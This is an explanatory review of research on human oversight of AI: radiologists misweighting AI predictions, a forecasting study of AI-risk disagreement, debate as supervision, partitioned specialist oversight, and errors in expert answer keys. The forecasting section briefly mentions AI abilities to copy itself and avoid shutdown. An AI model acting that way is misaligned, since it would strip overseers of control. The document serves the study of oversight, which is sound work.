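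For example, suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI's opinion were separate evidence, it would count in favour of the condition, because 30% is well above 10%, and combining the odds in full would take her to 72%. But the AI has looked at the same shadow, and its 30% may mean that the shadow is less worrying than she thought. Suppose that among 100 patients to whom she gives 40%, the AI gives 30% to 14 of the 40 who have the condition and to 26 of the 60 who don't. Of the 40 patients to whom the AI gives 30%, 14 have the condition, so she should lower her estimate to 35%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, a typical radiologist would raise it to about 50%.

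The radiologists in the experiment mistook knowledge they shared with the AI for separate knowledge. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while a perfectly rational doctor would have lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's evidence as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's prediction made those assessments worse.

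Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless training can correct these mistakes. For one common finding, they calculate that if missing it is harmful enough, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

Martin (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that average accuracy rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Martin counted all 15 findings that the AI predicted, while the main results of Agarwal and colleagues cover two broad ones. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy also tended to gain more. Neither pattern was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists.

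Radiologists may also change how they use an AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change. The radiologists may have learned when the tool was right, or they may have stopped questioning it, and we can't tell which from the rate of agreement.

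### Forecasters who understood each other and still disagreed

Weeks of discussion did little to settle a disagreement about AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They recruited 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The 11 sceptics were two experts in the field and nine "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record. The 11 concerned participants were all experts.

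For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
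| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small shift among the concerned group didn't come entirely from the discussions. Six of them lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

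The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

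The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

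When people start this far apart, new evidence can widen the gap even if they agree on what it means. Suppose both sides learn something that is ten times more likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. An estimate of 25% then rises to 77%, while an estimate of 0.1% rises only to 1%.

This is a problem for supervising AI through debate, which is supposed to narrow a dispute to a point the judge can check. These participants had already shared much of their evidence but still disagreed about how fast the world tends to change and how far to trust a long argument. A judge can't look up the answer to either question, and might side with whoever shares her assumptions. But the researchers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and nobody was trying to win over a judge, so the project wasn't a direct test of debate.

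Strong beliefs don't always stop people from learning. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* became more accurate despite their existing views about COVID-19. However, those claims had answers the researchers could check, unlike forecasts for 2100.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Experts in different fields may each be able to check only part of an answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure an AI's accuracy from judgments like this, which rule out an answer.

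1. Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field.
2. The organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is the one in that specialist's field.
3. A "yes" gives them the right answer. A "no" only rules out one wrong answer.

Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 patients into four kinds of disease and is right about 70% of them. If each patient goes to a randomly chosen specialist, about 250 will see the right one, and the other 750 will each have one wrong disease ruled out. The AI is wrong about roughly 225 of those 750. The specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong diseases, so the AI's answer will be the one ruled out for about 75 patients, or 10% of the 750. Multiplying that 10% by three gives the AI's true error rate, 30%.

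In general, if q is the share of rejections in which the AI gave some other answer, its estimated accuracy is

Â = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Here q is 0.9, so the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples.

This works only if the specialist rules out a wrong answer at random. If specialists instead rejected the most tempting wrong answer, and the AI had given that answer in all 225 of its mistakes, every mistake would match a rejection and the formula would put the AI's accuracy at 10%. Specialists must also recognise cases in their own field. If they wrongly rejected a tenth of those cases, the estimate would fall to about 64%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be unsure or biased and that their fields may overlap, and they suggest building on existing methods for such cases.

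A rejection also carries less information than a right answer. In the example, it takes about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 right answers. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it takes 7,100.

Yin and colleagues produced the rejections in their experiments from existing answer keys, so no specialists took part. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test for language models, a model's accuracy was 78.0% according to the full key. Estimates from 300 rejections averaged 77.0% but varied widely between runs. Using 300 known answers alone gave 78.3%, and adding a larger set of rejections gave 78.0%. The main benefit of adding them was to cut the estimate's typical error from 2.4 points to 1.8.

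Yin and colleagues also used rejections to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions, but the researchers tried two scoring methods and reported whichever worked better.

The specialists in this scheme can work out the answer together even if none of them knows it alone, because three rejections would leave only one of the four options. With only one specialist per question, the overseer learns how often the AI is wrong but can't locate most of its mistakes. In the example, the rejections expose only 75 of the 225 mistakes.

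### How reliable are the experts' own answers?

Studies of what people and AI systems know usually need an answer key, and for very hard questions the key comes from experts who can be wrong. GPQA contains 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. In the validation results given in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts in the same fields chose the key's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with full web access.

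Some of the mismatches were the second expert's mistakes, so the 65% doesn't mean that 35% of the key is wrong. To reduce the doubt, many researchers use only GPQA Diamond, 198 questions that both validating experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Two experts can still agree with a wrong key, for instance if they share the question writer's misconception.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. As of September 2026, the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results was 95.45%, which means the model's answers differed from the key on about nine questions. A few errors in the key could account for much of that difference. To find out whether the model or the key was right, an overseer would need experts more reliable than the ones who validated the questions.

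Other hard tests have more serious problems. The research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's report on the audit notes that the exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. An update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) describes a later review by the exam's makers, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count.

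Some of these disagreements may come from flaws in the questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) lists the kinds of flaw in the exam, including questions that omit conditions needed to reach an answer. Two experts who make different assumptions about the missing conditions can both reason correctly and still give different answers. Asking them to state their assumptions would expose the problem, which a majority vote could hide.

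Experts don't have time to recheck every test question, but they can start with the most suspicious ones. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a method for finding these. The researchers tried it on nine widely used tests, and experts who reviewed the flagged questions found problems in up to 84% of them.
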